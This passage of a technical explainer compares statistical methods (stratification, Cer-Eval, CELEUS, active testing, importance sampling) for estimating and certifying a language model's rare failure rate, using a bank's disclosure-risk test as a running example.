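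The joint test can do better. Without groups, a test that is certain to certify this model eventually must use at least 19,500 queries on average, as the section on sample sizes explained. With the two groups, the same kind of calculation gives a minimum of about 9,500. To get close to that minimum, the bank would have to guess both group rates well and send about a fifth of its queries to the risky group, whereas Neyman allocation would send half. About four fifths of the evidence would come from the safer group. Stratification reduces the number of queries the bank needs by about 80% for an estimate, but by at most about half for a certificate.

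### Cer-Eval and groups learned from the data

The bank's text rule relied on knowledge of its messages. *Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm that finds the groups during the evaluation. The algorithm starts with a small sample of evaluated test points and represents each point by an embedding, a list of numbers in which similar texts have similar values. It then assigns every other point to the group of its nearest evaluated neighbour. It tries several numbers of groups and keeps the partition with the narrowest confidence interval. It draws the next point from the group that contributes most to the remaining uncertainty, and repeats the process until the interval is narrow enough or the data run out.

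The paper's theory concerns the number of test points needed to estimate a model's average loss to within r, with error probability δ. If the evaluator knows only that losses lie between 0 and 1, this number is of the order of

(ln(1/δ) + ln ln(1/r)) / r².

With K suitable groups whose losses have variances v_k, the theorem reduces this to a fraction of the order of

ln(K + 1) · Σ max(v_k, r^(2/3)).

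The groups are suitable if none is too small for its variance. The term r^(2/3) is the price of having to estimate the variances.

At the bank's threshold, this penalty outweighs the benefit of grouping. A failure-free record needs an interval radius of 0.001, for which r^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times the variance of the bank's verdicts. Each additional group adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so the expression is about 4.5 times larger for the bank's two groups than for a single group. The algorithm's interval has the same weakness. Even if every response passed, it would take about 300,000 queries to shrink to a radius of 0.001. The algorithm would also have no basis for forming groups until the first failure, because all the evaluated points would have the same result.

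The abstract reports that Cer-Eval saves 20% to 40% of the test points, with estimation error comparable to a full evaluation's. Wang and colleagues tested it on MMLU (questions from 57 subjects), AlpacaEval (comparisons of written answers) and MATH (mathematics problems), using GPT-4o and three smaller models. For GPT-4o, it saved 30% to 40% on MMLU and MATH and about 10% on AlpacaEval, but with a permitted error 1.5 times that of the full evaluation. When the permitted error was the same as the full evaluation's, it saved 5% to 10% on MMLU and MATH.

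Allowing a larger error would, on its own, save more than Cer-Eval does. The Hoeffding formula sets the full evaluation's error, and under it a plain random sample needs only 1/1.5², or 44%, of the points if the error can be 1.5 times as large. An evaluator who knew the required precision in advance could therefore save 56% of the points without dividing them into groups. Cer-Eval's advantage is that the evaluator does not have to fix the precision beforehand.

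That advantage depends on the intervals remaining valid, and Cer-Eval's proof assumes a partition known in advance. The practical algorithm learns the partition from the same results it uses for the intervals. It can therefore put the observed failures in one group and the observed passes in another, so the second group looks safe partly because of how the algorithm formed it. *CELEUS* (2026), which presents a rival method, raises this objection and tests it in a synthetic setting chosen to expose the problem. In that setting, Cer-Eval's final interval missed the true value in 16.1% of runs, against a permitted 5%. The paper's theoretical objection concerns only the scope of Cer-Eval's proof, and it does not claim that adaptive partitions are invalid in general.

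Wang and colleagues observed no misses in their experiments, but ran each setting only 20 times. By the zero-failure rule, 20 runs without a miss show only that the miss rate is below 14%. The bank can avoid the problem by learning its groups from one set of results, perhaps from an earlier version of the model, and certifying on fresh queries. The old results then affect only how many queries the certificate needs.

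### Approximate Neyman allocation

Another way to form groups without the target's results is to give a smaller model the same prompts. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use such a model to generate ten answers to every prompt. They sort the answers by meaning and calculate the semantic entropy, which is zero if all the answers mean the same and rises as they disagree. They put the prompts with zero entropy in one group and divide the rest by entropy into four groups of equal size.

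The unknown standard deviation in Neyman's formula is replaced by an approximation. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues find the share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. They average this share over the group to get a value c_j, and allocate labels in proportion to

w_j · (√(c_j(1 − c_j)) + 0.75).

The groups and the allocation are fixed before the target model answers any queries, so the final estimate is unbiased even if the smaller model predicts the target's behavior poorly.

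The researchers compared this design with simple random sampling, proportional allocation, and Neyman allocation based on the target's true standard deviations. The label savings are the reduction in labels needed to match the mean squared error of simple random sampling.

| Benchmark | Prompts in the pool | Labels, simple random sampling | Labels, approximate Neyman | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
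| MMLU-Redux | 3,000 | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench (images and text) | 4,329 | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving is 22.9%. On MMLU-Redux, the method needs 30,000 answers from the smaller model to save 56 labels, which is worthwhile only if the labels are expensive. Labels could be expensive for GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because several experts may have to check each answer.

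A separate comparison on MMLU-Redux shows how much of the gain comes from the allocation. Averaged over five budgets, proportional allocation had 91.4% of the squared error of simple random sampling, the approximate rule had 83.7%, and true Neyman allocation had 82.8%. With 100 labels, the approximate rule had a lower error than the true one (80.7% against 85.7%), but this is probably noise, since the true rule is optimal apart from rounding. Each figure comes from 3,000 simulated samples and can move by about three points by chance.

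The approximation loses little on these benchmarks because the true standard deviations do not differ much. For rare failures, it would vary the sampling rates too little. The square root is at most 0.5, so the added 0.75 prevents the rule from sampling any group more than 1.67 times as heavily as another, while the bank's ideal ratio is about 19. Even in the best case, the rule would reduce the bank's variance by 37%, compared with 81% for true Neyman allocation. A smaller constant would allow a larger reduction, but the bank would rely more heavily on the assumption that disagreement among a small model's answers predicts which messages lead to a disclosure. Liu and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased and measure its squared error, but they give no confidence bound, so a certificate would still need one of the combined bounds above.

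## Choosing prompts with the help of a cheap predictor

Liu and colleagues use the smaller model only to set how many labels each group of prompts receives. A predictor can also provisionally grade every response. The evaluator then checks some of the responses, measures how wrong the predictions were, and corrects the total. Accurate predictions reduce the number of labels needed, and the estimate stays unbiased even if the predictions are poor.

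### A correction on ten responses

Suppose the bank has ten recorded responses and a person has time to check one. A classifier that takes little compute to run gives each response a surrogate score, its prediction of whether the judge will call the response a failure. Response A scores 0.7, response B scores 0.5, and the other eight score 0.05 each, so the average score is 0.16. Only A and H, one of the low-scoring responses, are failures, so the true failure rate is 20%.

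The bank draws one response with a known probability q, has a person check it, and calculates

average score + (verdict − score of the drawn response) / (10q),

where the verdict is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. With equal probabilities, A gives an estimate of 0.46, B gives −0.34, H gives 1.11, and each of the other seven gives 0.11. No single estimate is good, but their average is exactly 0.20.

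Dividing by q also keeps the estimate unbiased when the probabilities are unequal. A response drawn half as often counts twice as much when it is drawn, so the average correction equals the average error of all ten scores. Adding this correction to the average score cancels the scores and leaves the true rate. This works however poor the scores are, provided that the bank sets them before checking, gives every response some chance of selection, and knows that chance.

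Poor scores do increase the variance. For one draw from N responses it is

Σ (verdict_j − score_j)² / (N² q_j) − (average error)².

The best selection probabilities are proportional to the size of each score's error, which the bank can only guess. Suppose it draws A with probability 20%, B with 40%, and each of the others with 5%. H is a failure that the classifier missed, and the bank rarely selects it, so the estimate jumps to 2.06 when H is drawn. This raises the variance to 0.193, compared with 0.16 for a random check without scores. If H were a pass, the variance would be 0.011, compared with 0.09 for a random check.

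### How CELEUS builds its interval

In *CELEUS*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues turn this correction into a sequential method. The evaluator starts with a pool of N prompts, the target model's output for each, and a fixed set of surrogate scores. In each round, the evaluator draws one unchecked response, obtains its verdict and calculates a signal:

S_t = (earlier verdicts + scores of all the other responses) / N + (new verdict − its score) / (N · q_t).

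Each verdict permanently replaces the prediction for that prompt. If the bank checks A first, the first part of the next signal rises from 0.16 to 0.19, so the correction adds only 0.01 on average. The expected value of every signal, given everything seen so far, is the pool's true failure rate, even though the selection probabilities change from round to round.

The researchers choose those probabilities by guessing where the scores are most wrong. In their main tests, the score is the target model's uncertainty about an answer, calculated as one minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible answers. A small model answers the same questions, and the method favours those on which the target is confident but the small model disagrees, or on which the two agree but the target is unsure.

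Because these guesses can be wrong, the method spreads 40% of the selection probability evenly over the unchecked responses, so each keeps at least 0.4 times its chance under uniform sampling. This floor keeps the signals between about −2.5 and 3.5. Without it, one surprising verdict could produce a very large signal, and the evaluator would have to make very small bets to keep the wealth from becoming negative.

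The evaluator then bets on the signals, as in the earlier confidence sequences. For each candidate failure rate, half the starting wealth goes on the pool's rate being higher and half on its being lower. The evaluator rules out the candidate when the total reaches 40, which uses 2.5 percentage points of the permitted 5% error. The other 2.5 points cover the difference between the pool and the population it came from. Hoeffding's inequality limits that difference to

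√(ln(2/α₂) / 2N), with α₂ = 0.025,

and the evaluator widens the interval by this amount at both ends.

In the synthetic setting that exposed Cer-Eval's weakness, the intervals in *CELEUS* missed the true value in 2.1% of runs. On three real datasets, with 300 runs each, the miss rate was at most 1.3%. These tests examined only the interval at the stopping point. The software tries only 2,000 candidate rates, spaced 0.0005 apart, but the proof requires testing every possible rate. *CELEUS* describes a conservative version that would preserve the guarantee but does not test it.

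### How much of the saving comes from the predictor

The real tests used sentiment classification (SST-2), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and news topic classification (AG News). The researchers evaluated four large open models using two small ones, in six pairings with 50 runs each. They stopped when the interval's total width was 0.05.

| Median labels needed | SST-2 | MMLU | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
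| Pool size | 68,221 | 115,700 | 127,600 |
| Betting on uniform draws | 6,889 | 8,144 | 15,336 |
| CELEUS signal, no scores, uniform draws | 3,844 | 5,110 | 8,298 |
| Full CELEUS | 3,156 | 3,242 | 5,840 |
| CELEUS guided by the true errors (not possible in practice) | 2,698 | 1,923 | 4,238 |

The full method needs 54% to 62% fewer labels than betting on uniform draws. A version that draws prompts uniformly and uses no scores already achieves most of this reduction (82% of it on SST-2, 62% on MMLU and 74% on AG News). That version checks less than 7% of the pool, so its signal is almost the same as the latest verdict. The difference between the two uniform methods therefore probably comes from how they scale and place bets. Adding the predictor reduces the labels needed by the version without scores by a further 18%, 37% and 30%, respectively.

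A fixed random sample would have needed fewer labels than any of these practical versions. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval of width 0.05 from 2,952 labels, whatever the verdicts are, and an exact binomial interval needs only about 1,600. The advantage of the practical versions, as with Cer-Eval, is that the evaluator does not have to choose the precision beforehand.

Betting did better in a test on open-ended text. The researchers measured the toxicity of Qwen2.5-72B's continuations for a pool of 99,442 prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.047. CELEUS needed a median of 529 evaluations, 29% fewer than the 745.5 that betting on uniform draws needed to reach the same interval width. Both methods did much better than Hoeffding, which needed 2,952. The researchers chose the floor of 0.8 after trying five values on the same pool, which may favour their method. With this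 floor, the predictor controls only a fifth of the selection probability.

More accurate scores could reduce the number of labels much further. In another experiment, which used artificial scores of varying quality, scores with 80% less squared error than a baseline predictor's reduced the required labels by 77% to 84% on SST-2 and by 45% to 77% on MMLU. Selecting responses based on the true errors, rather than uniformly, reduced them by 33% to 52% on SST-2 and by 20% to 67% on MMLU. On SST-2, at least, accurate predictions matter more than the choice of which responses to check.

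### Labels saved and model calls saved

In the main tests, CELEUS saves labels but no calls to the target model, because it uses the target's answer probabilities for the whole pool before anyone checks an answer. For an evaluator who already has these outputs, *CELEUS* estimates that the extra computation is worthwhile once a label costs more than about one to three milliseconds of computing time.

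If the evaluator has to pay for the target model's answers, the method can cost more than it saves. On MMLU, it saves 4,902 labels compared with betting on uniform draws but requires 107,556 more answers, or about 22 for every label saved. At the bank's price of 1.2 cents per Opus response, that is 26 cents per label saved. This is worth paying if a person would take two minutes to supply the label, but not if a Haiku judge would supply it for 0.16 cents.

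The toxicity test could also have saved calls to the large target model, because it based both the scores and the selection on text from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. An evaluator would need the target model's continuations only for the selected prompts. But saving about 216 evaluations would require 99,442 continuations from the smaller model.

### From the pool to the population

The correction for the pool size makes the published method impractical at the bank's threshold. To reduce it to 0.001, the bank would need

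N = ln(80) / (2 × 0.001²),

or about 2.2 million prompts. Generating the responses with Opus would cost about $26,000, or half that in batch mode. Even then the correction would use up the entire threshold, so the bank could not certify the model unless it proved that the pool contained no failures at all. In the published tests the correction was between 0.004 and 0.006, which hardly matters for an interval of width 0.05 but is several times the bank's threshold.

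A better inequality reduces this correction, but checking more responses from the same pool does not. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the bank could replace Hoeffding's inequality with the exact binomial calculation. If a model fails 1 time in 1,000, a pool of 100,000 responses has about a 2.3% chance of containing 80 or fewer failures, which is within the 2.5% available. The bank could therefore certify the model after showing, with 97.5% confidence, that the pool contains at most 80 failures. The 100,000 responses would cost about $1,200.

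The betting rule would still need changing. If every surrogate score is zero and every response passes, the published stake limits and a floor of 0.4 mean the evaluator needs at least 28,500 labels to exclude a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for the pool alone. That is more than nine times the failure-free minimum, mainly because the stakes have to allow for signals as high as 3.5.

An evaluator who only wants to certify the pool does not need to correct for the population. The bank could use its whole archive as the pool, but the certificate would then cover only the one recorded response to each message, not what the model might answer if it received the same messages again.

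### Active testing without a certificate

The same weighting can also help evaluators who want only a good estimate. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) uses a predictor to choose which items to label, then reweights the observed losses to remove the selection bias. Earlier versions of active testing retrained the predictor after each new label, which takes a lot of compute for language models. Berrada and colleagues instead build the predictor once, by putting a few labelled examples in a model's prompt, and leave it fixed.

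They tested Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters on four text-classification tasks, with up to 400 labels. Guided selection reduced the estimation error by a median of 32% compared with random selection. The paper measures squared error, which is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so guided selection needs about a third fewer labels for the same precision. A model with 4 billion parameters was good enough to guide the evaluation of the 70-billion model.

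This approach can also reduce the number of target calls. In one variant, the evaluator runs the target only on items selected by the small model's uncertainty. In another, the evaluator already has all the labels and uses them to choose which items to run the target on. The second variant beat random selection on three of the four datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth.

Berrada and colleagues also tested an estimator that uses the predictor's simulated labels without correcting them with real ones. It usually did worse. If the predictor is fixed, the estimate stays the same however many labels the evaluator collects. Such an estimator would be dangerous for the bank, because its estimate would never reflect a failure that the predictor had missed.

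Even the corrected estimate does not support a certificate on its own. The researchers judge its accuracy from one run using the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the weighted losses and measures how much their average varies. They acknowledge that the bootstrap has no theoretical guarantee here. Their nominal 95% intervals for the estimation error contained the true error 88% of the time. If every response passed, the bootstrap would give an error of zero, just as the standard error is zero for a group without failures.

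Guided selection is also sensitive to wrong labels. It worked poorly on SST-2 when the 70-billion-parameter model served as both predictor and target. Of the 136 items with the highest losses, 67% had wrong labels, and removing all 136 solved the problem. A mislabeled item behaves like response H, since both models are confident about it and the selection rule seldom picks it, but its label produces a large loss when it is picked.

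### Predictions from earlier models

An evaluator who has already tested other models on the same questions can use those results as the predictor. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) predict how likely a new model is to answer each question correctly and update the predictions after every answer. The correct answers are already known, so each question skipped saves a call to the new model. Hsu and Shekhar take the prediction model from Wu, Nair and Candès, whose own intervals are valid only if the number of questions is fixed in advance.

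Hsu and Shekhar build confidence sequences in two ways. In the first, they bet on the corrected estimate from the ten-response example. In the second, they use likelihood ratios. For each candidate average accuracy, they find the question-by-question probabilities that have this average and are hardest to tell apart from the predictions. They then measure how much better the predictions explain each new answer than those probabilities do. If the predictions are exactly right, no other valid test gathers evidence faster on average under the same selection rule.

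Wrong predictions slow the likelihood-ratio method more than the betting method, because the likelihood-ratio method bets directly on them. The betting method is more affected by low selection probabilities, which limit its stake. For a candidate accuracy near 100%, the largest stake is about 1/2 under uniform selection, but only about 1/21 if some questions have a twentieth of their uniform probability.

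Hsu and Shekhar tested both methods on simulated models answering 500 questions. No selection rule was best throughout, and uniform selection was often competitive, especially with the betting method. In a test where the evaluator knew the true probabilities, betting with guided selection did much worse than betting with uniform selection. They show the results as curves and give no overall percentage saved. They also warn that the version they implemented, which tests a limited grid of candidate accuracies, is not in general a valid confidence sequence.

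| Method | Needed in advance | What guided selection saves | Guarantee | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CELEUS* | Target outputs and scores for the whole pool | Labels or judgments | Confidence sequence for the pool and the population | 54% to 62% fewer labels than betting on uniform draws |
| Berrada and colleagues | Predictions from a small model | Labels, and target calls in some variants | Unbiased estimate, no proven interval | 32% lower error for the same number of labels |
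| Hsu and Shekhar | Earlier models' results on the same questions | Target calls | Confidence sequence in theory, not for the grid version | No overall figure, uniform selection often competitive |

A set of 500 questions is also too small for the bank's threshold. If each question has one fixed verdict, the failure rate is either zero or at least 1 in 500. To rule out a nonzero rate with 95% confidence under uniform selection, the evaluator has to ask 475 of the 500 questions and see no failures.

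### When a new model fails in a new place

Results from earlier models are least informative about the failures that a new model introduces. Hsu and Shekhar simulated new models whose accuracy or pattern of difficult questions differed from their predecessors', and the intervals shrank more slowly for these models. In theory the intervals remain valid, because the proof does not require accurate predictions, but the evaluator needs more queries when the predictions are bad.

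Suppose earlier models failed only on the 5% of the bank's messages that mention another person. The bank spreads 40% of its queries evenly over all messages and sends the other 60% to this group. If the new model fails 1 time in 1,000, and only within the group, the first failure appears after about 80 queries on average, compared with 1,000 under uniform sampling. If all its failures are among the other 95% of messages, the first appears after about 2,500 queries on average. The bank then has a 30% chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 queries, compared with 5% under uniform sampling.

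The bank therefore cannot certify the model after 3,000 clean queries. It has to allow for a model whose failures all lie where it samples least, and the failure-free minimum rises accordingly:

| Smallest selection probability, relative to uniform | Clean queries needed (ε = 1 in 1,000, 95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 |
| 0.8 | 3,744 |
| 0.4 | 7,488 |
| 0.05 | 59,914 |
| 0 | no certificate possible |

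These figures assume that the pool is much larger than the number of queries and that the messages with the lowest probability could contain all the failures. With a floor of 0.8, the bank still finds failures of the old kind about five times as fast as with uniform sampling, and a flawless model needs only 25% more queries. Lower floors make sense for finding known kinds of failure quickly, but showing that a new model has no other kinds then takes many more queries.

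## Importance sampling over prompts

In importance sampling, the evaluator draws prompts from a proposal distribution where failures are more common than in real use, then weights each result to correct for the difference. When failures are concentrated on few prompts, this can give a precise estimate with fewer queries than any method described so far. It helps much less with a certificate, which also has to cover the prompts that the evaluator rarely draws.

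### The weighted estimator

Let P(x) be the probability of message x in the bank's distribution and G(x) its probability in the proposal. Its weight is w(x) = P(x)/G(x), so a message that the proposal draws ten times too often counts a tenth as much. The bank draws n messages from G and calculates

(1/n) Σ w(x_i) · f_i,

where f_i is 1 if response i fails and 0 if it passes. With q(x) again standing for the chance that a response to x fails, the average of each term is

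Σ G(x) · w(x) · q(x) = Σ P(x) · q(x) = p.

The estimate is therefore unbiased as long as the proposal gives every message that can fail some chance of selection. The bank also has to know the weights, which is easy for an archive because the bank sets the probability of drawing each message.

Suppose the bank sends half its queries to the 5% of messages that mention another person. These messages have a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and all others have a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, so one failure among the others moves the estimate as much as 19 failures among messages that mention another person.

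The variance of the estimate is

(1/n) [Σ P(x)² q(x) / G(x) − p²],

which becomes very large if the proposal rarely draws a message that can fail. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, gives an example from project planning. The task is to estimate the chance that a software project with ten steps, which takes about 18 days on average, takes more than 70. When Owen made all ten steps four times as long on average, one of the 10,000 simulated projects carried 43% of the total weight, and the whole sample was worth about five equally weighted ones. Lengthening only the four steps that hold up the rest of the project reduced the variance about 1,200-fold compared with plain simulation.

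### The best proposal

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum in the variance formula is smallest when G(x) is proportional to P(x)√q(x). If every message either always fails or never fails, this proposal draws only failing messages, each with weight p, so a single query gives the exact failure rate. Owen calls this proposal perfect "but unattainable". To use it, the bank would have to know which messages fail and their total probability, which is the failure rate it is trying to estimate.

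Kim and colleagues give the best proposal as P(x)q(x)/p, without the square root. The two formulas agree when each message either always passes or always fails, but not when the same message can do both. If every message has some chance of failing, sampling in proportion to P(x)q(x) gives a variance of p(1 − p)/n, the same as simple random sampling. This is why sending 95% of the queries to the risky group saved no queries in the stratified example.

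Evaluators don't know q(x) in advance, so they learn a proposal from the failures they find. *Optimality in importance sampling* (Llorente and Martino, 2025) surveys the optimal proposals that these adaptive methods try to approximate.

### The cross-entropy method

Reuven Rubinstein developed the cross-entropy method in the 1990s. It searches a family of simple distributions for the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the ideal proposal. Kim and colleagues apply it to prompt templates with slots for names and numbers, and their proposal has a separate table of probabilities for each slot. The algorithm works as follows:

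1. Start with the original distribution as the proposal.
2. Draw N prompts from the current proposal and judge the model's answers.
3. Keep the failures and their weights. If there are none, leave the proposal unchanged and return to step 2.
4. For each slot, calculate every value's weighted share of the failures.
5. Move the slot's probabilities a tenth of the way towards these shares and return to step 2, for ten rounds in all.
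6. For the final proposal, draw from the original distribution with probability m and from the learned one otherwise.

The weights in step 4 correct for differences between the proposal and the original population, so the shares estimate how failures are distributed in that population. If one value appears in 1 of 31 prompts but in 82% of failures, the learned proposal would draw it about 55% of the time after ten rounds.

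Separate tables cannot record which values cause failures together. If half the failures come from 35 × 43 and half from 20 × 17, the learned proposal also draws 35 × 17 and 20 × 43, which wastes about half of the queries it concentrates on these values.

Step 6 follows *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995). The final proposal draws every prompt with at least m times its original probability, so no weight can exceed 1/m. Hesterberg generally uses m between 0.1 and 0.5.

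The limit on the weights also helps when one sample is used to estimate several quantities. In one of Hesterberg's examples, a proposal designed for a rare event reduces the variance of that event's estimated probability 37-fold but raises the variance of the estimated mean 1,433-fold. The bank could have the same problem if it learned a proposal from one kind of failure and used the responses to estimate the rates of three others. With m at 10%, the variance of each of those three estimates could be at most about ten times what simple random sampling would give.

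In many engineering problems, the outcome is a number, such as the load on a bridge, and failure means exceeding a limit. The evaluator can then start with a lower limit that some samples exceed and raise it in stages. A pass-or-fail verdict has no intermediate stages, so the evaluator has to find the first failures by chance. If the model never fails, the proposal never changes, and the bank can only use the zero-failure rule. Even the smallest setting in the five-nines study uses ten rounds of 500 prompts, or 5,000 in total, which is more than the 2,995 that the zero-failure rule requires.

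### The five-nines study

Kim and colleagues built nine templates from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each template has about 100,000 possible prompts. They tested three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A model answered each prompt between 4 and 24 times, and the majority answer counted as its response. A wrong majority answer or a tie counted as a failure.

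On some problems, most of a model's failures had a single cause. In a problem about sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures involved a ratio with one cup of water, which the model needlessly converted into teaspoons. In a juggling problem, 82% of gpt-oss's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In a fruit-harvest problem, 81% of Gemini's failures occurred when the number of plots was 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

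The study defines the gain as the number of prompts that uniform sampling needs for a given interval width, divided by the number that importance sampling needs, including the learning rounds. The table shows some of the results with m at 10%.

| Model and problem | Votes | Estimated failure rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, fruit harvest | 4 | 0.870% | 1.06 |
| Gemini, fruit harvest | 8 | 0.127% | 2.75 |
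| Gemini, fruit harvest | 16 | 0.095% | 156.22 |
| Qwen, fish lengths | 4 | 0.150% | 3.68 |
| Qwen, fish lengths | 16 | 0.061% | 16.41 |
| gpt-oss, juggling | 8 | 0.142% | 2.89 |
| gpt-oss, juggling | 24 | 0.034% | 4.45 |
| Gemini, popcorn | 16 | 2.59% | 1.00 |

The gain of 156 is exceptional. Across the 52 combinations of model, template and number of votes with this value of m, the median gain is 2.8 and the second-highest is 17. The gain is below 2 in 18 of them. With other values of m, it falls as low as 0.95, meaning importance sampling needed slightly more prompts than uniform sampling.

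In the exceptional case, the study's concentration measures are at their maximum for both numbers being multiplied, so practically all the failures came from 35 × 43. This multiplication appears in 1 of 540 prompts. Since the overall failure rate is 0.095%, about half of the prompts containing it fail.

Voting removes scattered errors and leaves systematic ones, which a proposal can learn. The median gain rises from about 2.0 with the fewest votes to about 4.6 with the most. Kim and colleagues expect their method to work less well without voting, and they report no gains for single answers. Single answers are what matter to the bank, because a customer sees one reply and a later vote cannot undo a disclosure.

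Voting also multiplies the number of queries. The study counts one inference per prompt however many answers the model gives, so 1,000 inferences with 16 votes each are 16,000 queries by the bank's count. This doesn't affect the gain over uniform sampling, which used the same number of votes.

### How the study measured the gains

Generating fresh answers for every experiment would have taken too much computation, so Kim and colleagues stored 16 to 40 answers per prompt and drew each vote from them at random, with replacement. Both sampling methods used the same stored answers, so the comparison is fair, but the failure rates reflect the stored answers more than the model. For example, if a model gives the same wrong answer to a prompt 30% of the time, a vote of 16 fresh answers fails 7% of the time, while a vote drawn from only 16 stored answers fails 15% of the time on average.

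Resampling also affects the results for models with no observed failures. With eight votes, 10 of the 27 combinations of model and template had no observed failures. The researchers left these out of the gains and reported an exact binomial interval from 0 to 0.00053%, which matches a million independent votes at 99% confidence. For Qwen with 16 votes, however, there are only enough stored answers for about 100,000 independent votes, one per prompt. That supports an upper limit of about 0.0053%, which is ten times higher and above the 0.001% maximum failure rate for five-nines reliability. The lowest rate that the study estimated from observed failures was 0.017%.

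The intervals for importance sampling rely on a normal approximation. To check them, the researchers drew 100 sets of samples for each setting, computed a 99% interval from each set, and kept only the settings where at least 98 of the 100 intervals contained the true failure rate. A setting whose intervals miss the true rate 5% of the time still has a 12% chance of passing this check. From the settings that passed, they reported those that needed the fewest prompts for each interval width. An evaluator with a new model cannot select settings this way, because the check requires the true failure rate. The published gains therefore show what the method can achieve with well-chosen settings, and an evaluator who has to choose settings in advance should expect smaller gains.

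Kim and colleagues reuse the prompts from the learning rounds in the final estimate. The estimate stays unbiased if each result is weighted according to the proposal that produced it. Owen warns against giving more influence to rounds with a lower estimated variance, because that variance is usually correlated with the round's estimate. A round that happens to miss the heavily weighted failures has both a low estimated failure rate and a low estimated variance. Owen suggests weighting round k by √k instead, regardless of the results.

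### A cluster that the proposal never finds

For Gemini on the fruit-harvest problem with 16 votes, the upper end of the study's 99% interval is 0.097%, just below the bank's threshold of 0.1%. Kim and colleagues had stored answers to every possible prompt, so they could check that the proposal had not missed a group of failures, but an evaluator who samples only some of the prompts cannot make this check.

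Suppose the bank's model discloses account details in response to two kinds of message. Messages that quote another customer's reference number make up 1.4 in 1,000 of the archive, and half of them cause a failure. Messages that mix two languages make up 0.5 in 1,000, and all of them cause a failure. The true failure rate is 1.2 in 1,000, so a certificate would be false. The cross-entropy method has found the messages with reference numbers but not the ones that mix languages. The bank draws 90% of its queries from messages with reference numbers and 10% from the whole archive.

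Each query then has a chance of 0.1 × 0.0005, or 1 in 20,000, of reaching a message in mixed languages. The probability that 10,000 queries miss all of them is

(1 − 0.00005)^10,000 = 61%.

In those runs, the estimate is about 0.70 in 1,000 and the usual 95% upper limit is about 0.71, so the bank would certify a model whose failure rate is 20% above the threshold.

In the other 39% of runs, the bank finds at least one such message. Each has a weight of 10, so a single one raises the estimate by 1 in 1,000, to 1.7 in 1,000. The estimator is unbiased, so the estimates average exactly 1.2 in 1,000 over all runs, but most are well below the true rate. The plain zero-failure rule, with only 2,995 queries, would pass this model 2.7% of the time.

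| Share drawn from the original distribution (m) | Largest possible weight | Chance that 10,000 queries miss the second cluster | Queries needed to reduce that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 61% | 59,900 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 22% | 20,000 |
| 50% | 2 | 8% | 12,000 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.7% | 5,990 |

When the proposal rarely draws from part of the failure region, the sample can miss that part without any sign of it. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a normal variable, where values far above or far below zero count as failures. Suppose the limits are 3 and −3, and the proposal is a normal distribution centred on 3. Half of the failure probability lies below −3, but the proposal draws a value there only about once in a billion times, with a weight of at least 730,000. In any realistic sample,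 the estimate settles at half the true probability, with a small reported error.

In an experiment with two failure regions, Arief and colleagues found that a cross-entropy method using a single normal distribution consistently underestimated the probability by about 50%, even though it reported a relative error below 5% for all but the rarest events they tested. Owen gives a similar example in which the estimate is about half the true value. A mixture of two normal distributions performed well in Arief and colleagues' experiment, but an evaluator has to suspect a second region before adding a component for it. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) also notes that estimates become less stable when there are several failure regions.

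### The cost of a valid upper bound

Mixing in the original distribution makes a valid bound possible, because every weighted result then lies between 0 and 1/m. The betting test stays valid if the weighted result w(x) · f replaces the verdict, because its average is still p, wherever the failures lie. The bank can update the proposal after every query, as long as it fixes each proposal before drawing from it and keeps the original distribution's share at m. The learning rounds can therefore count towards the certificate.

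This validity requires more queries. Like the floor on selection probabilities in predictor-guided sampling, a share of m multiplies the minimum number of queries needed when no failures occur by about 1/m. With m at 10%, certifying a model that never fails takes 29,956 queries, compared with about 150 million using Hoeffding's inequality.

Importance sampling can still save queries if the model fails occasionally and the bank knows which group of messages the failures come from. Suppose this group makes up 1 in 1,000 of the archive's messages and half of the messages in it cause a failure, so the overall failure rate is 1 in 2,000. The bank draws a share m of its queries from the whole archive and the rest from this group.

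| Share drawn from the whole archive (m) | Queries to estimate the rate to within a fifth | Average queries to certify the model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (simple random sampling) | 192,000 | 19,500 |
| 90% | 1,800 | 6,700 |
| 50% | 290 | 12,000 |
| 10% | 120 | 59,900 |

With m at 10%, an estimate needs 1,600 times fewer queries than with simple random sampling, but a certificate needs three times as many. The known failures account for half of the permitted failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The bank must show that all messages outside the group together add less than the other half. This takes about 6,000 queries outside the group with no failures, and queries inside the group don't count toward it.

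Drawing 10% of the queries from the known group is enough to measure its failure rate and reduces the number of queries needed for a certificate by about two thirds. These figures assume that the bank has already found the group and that the model never fails elsewhere. At the maximum stake, one failure outside the group reduces the wealth to zero.

The gains in the five-nines study therefore do not carry over to certificates. They apply to estimates with a relative standard error of around 1%. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, uniform sampling would need about 10 million prompts to reach that precision. The bank can make its decision with a few thousand or tens of thousands of prompts, and most of those have to cover the whole archive.

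### Certified bounds in vehicle testing

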